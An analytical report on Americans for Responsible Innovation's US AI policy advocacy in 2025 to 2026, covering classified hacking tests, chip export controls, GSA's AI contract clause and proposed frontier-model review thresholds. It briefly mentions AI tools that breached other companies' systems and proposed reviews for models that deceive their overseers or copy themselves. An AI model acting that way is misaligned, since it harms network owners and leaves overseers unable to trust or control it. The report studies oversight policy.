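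Government testing of AI models has expanded, though not quite as ARI proposed. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary, classified tests of how well leading models can hack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The federation, a science policy group, wants outside experts to check the assessments because nobody independent can currently catch a mistake.

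ARI had wanted AISI to be the government's main source of expertise on these risks. The order gives the NSA the central role in hacking tests, and the tests do not cover biological weapons. NIST has continued its own work. Kelley reported in July that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

The administration finalized the hacking tests by August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). ARI's confidential channel was meant for such incidents. The White House did not immediately explain how it would measure or report the results. It still had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains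 hidden* (2026).

On lab security, the order's text in the Federal Register (2026) includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which shares the aim of recommendation 8. But hacking tests measure what a model can do to other people's networks, while recommendation 9 was about whether an intruder could get into the lab's own network.

The order also does little about the labs that would escape ARI's contract conditions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of models before release. These labs do face some state regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, though a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Whistleblower protections also depend on Congress, and in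 autumn 2026 ARI was still urging the Senate to pass them.

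## Export controls, government purchasing and model oversight, 2025 to 2026

ARI asked the Trump administration to keep and adjust the AI diffusion framework, a BIS rule that covered exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of closed models. BIS issued the rule a week before President Trump took office. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, adversaries such as China faced strict bans, and most of the world fell in between.

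A country in the middle tier could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if it reached an agreement with the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank. A company based there, such as the Emirati firm G42, could also apply for a much higher limit of its own. It would have to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Its imports would then no longer count toward the country's limit.

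### ARI's case for the diffusion framework

ARI expressed its support for the framework mainly in press statements. The rule's docket, BIS-2025-0001, received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but none is confirmed to be from ARI.

Before the rule's release, Carson urged BIS to be strict and predicted that "Big Tech is going to whine and moan" (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*). Once the rule was out, Carson argued in a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that adversaries were getting American technology through intermediary countries. A ban on sales to China does little if a reseller elsewhere can buy the chips and ship them on. The limits in the middle tier restricted how many chips could leak this way, and the security commitments were meant to prevent the leaks. The tiers were a crude measure of trust, though,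 since the middle one included NATO members such as Poland.

ARI also proposed tying a country's access to chips to its know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Even with a limit on imports, a data center that bought its chips legally could still rent them to a Chinese developer, and KYC rules for American cloud providers would not necessarily cover a data center owned by a local company. ARI's proposal would give the local government a reason to regulate such data centers.

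ARI's wish to extend the controls to open models is harder to defend. A company can sell chips to Japan and not to China, but people in any country can download weights once a developer publishes them. An export control on open weights would therefore amount to a ban on publishing them, at least for the most capable models. That might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but ARI did not specify in its statement which models it meant.

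### Comments on the framework and its rescission

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 29, 2025), Anthropic strongly supported the rule and asked the administration to strengthen it. It called the framework essential for competing with China and reducing chip smuggling. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, and the rule's controls on closed weights also protected assets like its own.

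The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS that American success depends on spreading American models around the world. It argued that only global use gives developers the data they need for research at that scale. This argument is stronger against the limits on chips than against those on weights, because a developer can collect data from foreign users while keeping the weights on US servers. American companies could still lose customers if chips are scarce abroad, since users far from those servers get slower responses and some governments want their data kept at home.

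On May 13, 2025, two days before the framework's main requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework. The comment period was still open. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), the under secretary in charge of BIS told staff not to enforce the framework in the meantime, and a formal notice was to follow. BIS could act so quickly partly because export rules are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment requirements.

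Carson responded mildly in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, calling the framework "an important step forward" and asking the administration to plug the remaining leaks. ARI had also welcomed new restrictions on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export controls.

An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) set out several possible next steps, including repeal without a replacement and separate deals with individual governments. It recommended keeping some version of the country tiers. Separate deals would let the US government adapt its terms to each buyer, but security conditions could also become bargaining chips in trade or investment talks.

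In March 2025 the White House budget office moved to block about $20 million for BIS, which Senator Patty Murray said was more than a tenth of the agency's budget. Axios (2025) reported that ARI objected publicly. The objection was consistent with ARI's request for more BIS funding the year before. It would apply under either president's export policy, since both need officials to enforce them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

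Export law covers shipping chips but does not explicitly cover remote access to them, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to remote access.

ARI backed the Remote Access Security Act in its March 2025 comment, shortly before House members introduced the current version on April 7. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) shows that two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a companion bill in the Senate in December, and that it went to the Banking Committee. The House bill went to the same committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill's last action as January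 13, 2026, and no Senate vote is known.

The act would complement know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It would let the government control remote access, but cloud providers would need to know who their customers were to comply.

### GSA's draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use to buy technology. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause for AI contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that GSA used its comment process for routine contract updates instead of ordinary rulemaking. GSA later extended the comment deadline to April 3.

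ARI filed its comment alone on April 2, its second confirmed comment to a federal agency after the one on the AI Action Plan. The dispute was over a license in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that would have let the government use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies" and overrode any conflicting terms of service.

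GSA specified that vendors would not have to retrain their models or change the weights. Some refusals come from a model's training and others from separate filters that the vendor adds. A vendor would probably have had to turn off a filter that blocked a lawful request, but it could have kept the trained refusals.

The draft came out during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), ARI argued that vendors' policies rule out some harmful uses that the law allows. It gave three examples:

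- A benefits agency could build psychological profiles of applicants and target those most likely to give up on an appeal.
- Police could combine public posts and communications metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) to map people's behavior.
- An agency could continuously monitor its employees' communications and social media for signs of disloyalty.

The police example is the most convincing, because AI could turn information that officers may already collect into detailed surveillance of large numbers of people. The benefits example is weaker. ARI claimed that no current law prohibits such profiling, but an agency that denied someone benefits because they seemed unlikely to appeal, rather than because they were ineligible, would be open to legal challenge.

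ARI's second argument was that each administration interprets the law for itself. It cited surveillance and drone strikes under President Obama, which continued for years before courts meaningfully reviewed them. Human bureaucracies are slow, which gives courts and Congress time to step in, but ARI warned that an agency using AI could cut off benefits or open investigations across the country before a judge ruled.

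An obvious objection is that AI companies, unlike the government, are not elected. A vendor's policy is a poor substitute for a law, since the vendor can change it to win a contract and an agency can look for a more willing supplier. ARI's argument about speed still has merit, because a vendor's refusal can delay a doubtful program even if it cannot settle whether the program should exist.

The draft was also less rigid than ARI suggested, because the agency and the vendor could agree to change the license for a particular order. This would have helped a vendor whose product the agency badly needed, but probably not a vendor with many competitors.

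ARI asked GSA to reconsider the changes but offered no alternative wording. Other groups also objected to the license. MacKenzie, in *ARI warns GSA*, quoted the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, as warning that the proposal could undermine the government's adoption of AI. In a joint comment filed on April 3, four civil-society groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026), said vendors would struggle to comply because a model's training or safety rules might restrict many lawful uses. GSA's exemption for retraining answers part of that objection, but not the part about safety rules.

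### The revised clause

GSA dropped the broad license in a second draft in June. The new version limited the government to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA took comments on this draft until August 3 and held a public listening session in July. ARI has no confirmed comment on the second draft.

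At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an exception to its purchasing rules that lets officials use new contract language before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on October 19 and that another public comment period will come with the formal rule. Will does not mention a return of the "any lawful" license when describing the changes. The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

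The June change gave ARI most of what it wanted, though it would not prevent all three of ARI's examples. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could no longer rely on the license to use the same system for profiling applicants. It could still write a new contract for profiling with a willing vendor, but vendors would know what they were agreeing to and could refuse.

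ARI's concern about how each administration interprets the rules also still applies. The final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content," and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that people could read that phrase in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another of the four groups, thought the final version was a significant improvement but left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’*.

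There are no known comments from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on three other federal inquiries related to its interests: OSTP's on regulatory reform, CAISI's on the security of AI agents and the Commerce Department's on its AI exports program. The news items ARI listed from September 9 to October 19, 2026, included press statements and coalition letters but no agency comments.

### The May 2026 letter on frontier models

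On May 11, 2026, Carson sent President Trump a letter, rather than a docket comment, about reports that the administration planned to screen frontier models before their release. Anthropic had recently restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and Carson argued that such models had become too dangerous to leave to voluntary oversight by developers.

Carson proposed that the government choose which developers to review by how much money they spend or earn. In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) set out two tests, either of which would be enough:

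- The developer spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier model training in the previous 12 months.
- The developer makes frontier models and earns at least $500 million a year from AI products and services.

The government would count affiliated companies together, so that a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up.

Carson chose this approach because a threshold based on a model's characteristics could quickly go out of date. A model's abilities now depend not only on its training but also on how much computing power it uses when it runs and on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. Carson also wanted to spare small companies. The letter cited a 2025 paper in which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating frontier developers as companies.

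An example shows how this differs from the older threshold of 10²⁶ operations per model. Suppose that computing costs $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations, and that a developer trains five frontier models in a year with 3 × 10²⁵ operations each. Every model costs

3 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 10¹⁸ operations per dollar = $30 million.

None of the models reaches 10²⁶ operations, so the older threshold would not cover any of them. But the developer has spent $150 million in total, so ARI's test would cover it. That seems better if the developer combines the models into one powerful system or uses what it learns from each to improve the next.

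If the price of computing fell by half, the same five models would cost $75 million, and the developer would escape review unless it earned $500 million from AI, even though the models would be just as capable. Falling prices would weaken ARI's threshold year by year unless the government lowered it, but they would not affect a threshold measured in computing operations.

ARI's tests also don't fully match its own reasoning. If scaffolding matters so much, a company could build a dangerous agent on someone else's model without training a frontier model of its own, and neither test would cover it. The letter also doesn't define "frontier", so the government would still have to judge models before deciding which spending counts. The tests work better as a first filter for companies that deserve attention than as a measure of danger.

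### Review and enforcement

Carson asked that reviews cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as hacking. He suggested that the government also consider other dangers, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves. Under his proposal, CAISI would at least give technical advice until Congress could create a dedicated agency.

The letter's enforcement proposals were firmer than those in ARI's comment on the AI Action Plan, which set no passing standard for labs' security tests. A developer seeking federal contracts would have to complete an evaluation of its model and receive approval to release it. Carson also wanted to require reports under the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the unfinished BIS reporting rule, and asked for a new Commerce Department office that could impose civil penalties.

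An agency could abuse such powers by delaying a developer's model to gain leverage in a contract dispute, a realistic concern after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Carson proposed that an agency's reviewers step aside when the agency was in a dispute with the company under review. Under the proposal, the government would also publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details, and congressional auditors could inspect the program.

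President Trump's order of June 2 set up only the voluntary hacking tests, without the wider reviews or the enforcement that Carson wanted. In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for binding federal safety standards. By then ARI was also worried about how the government was using its existing influence, and claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If so, developers already faced something close to a licensing system, without the published methods and protections against conflicts of interest that Carson had requested in May.
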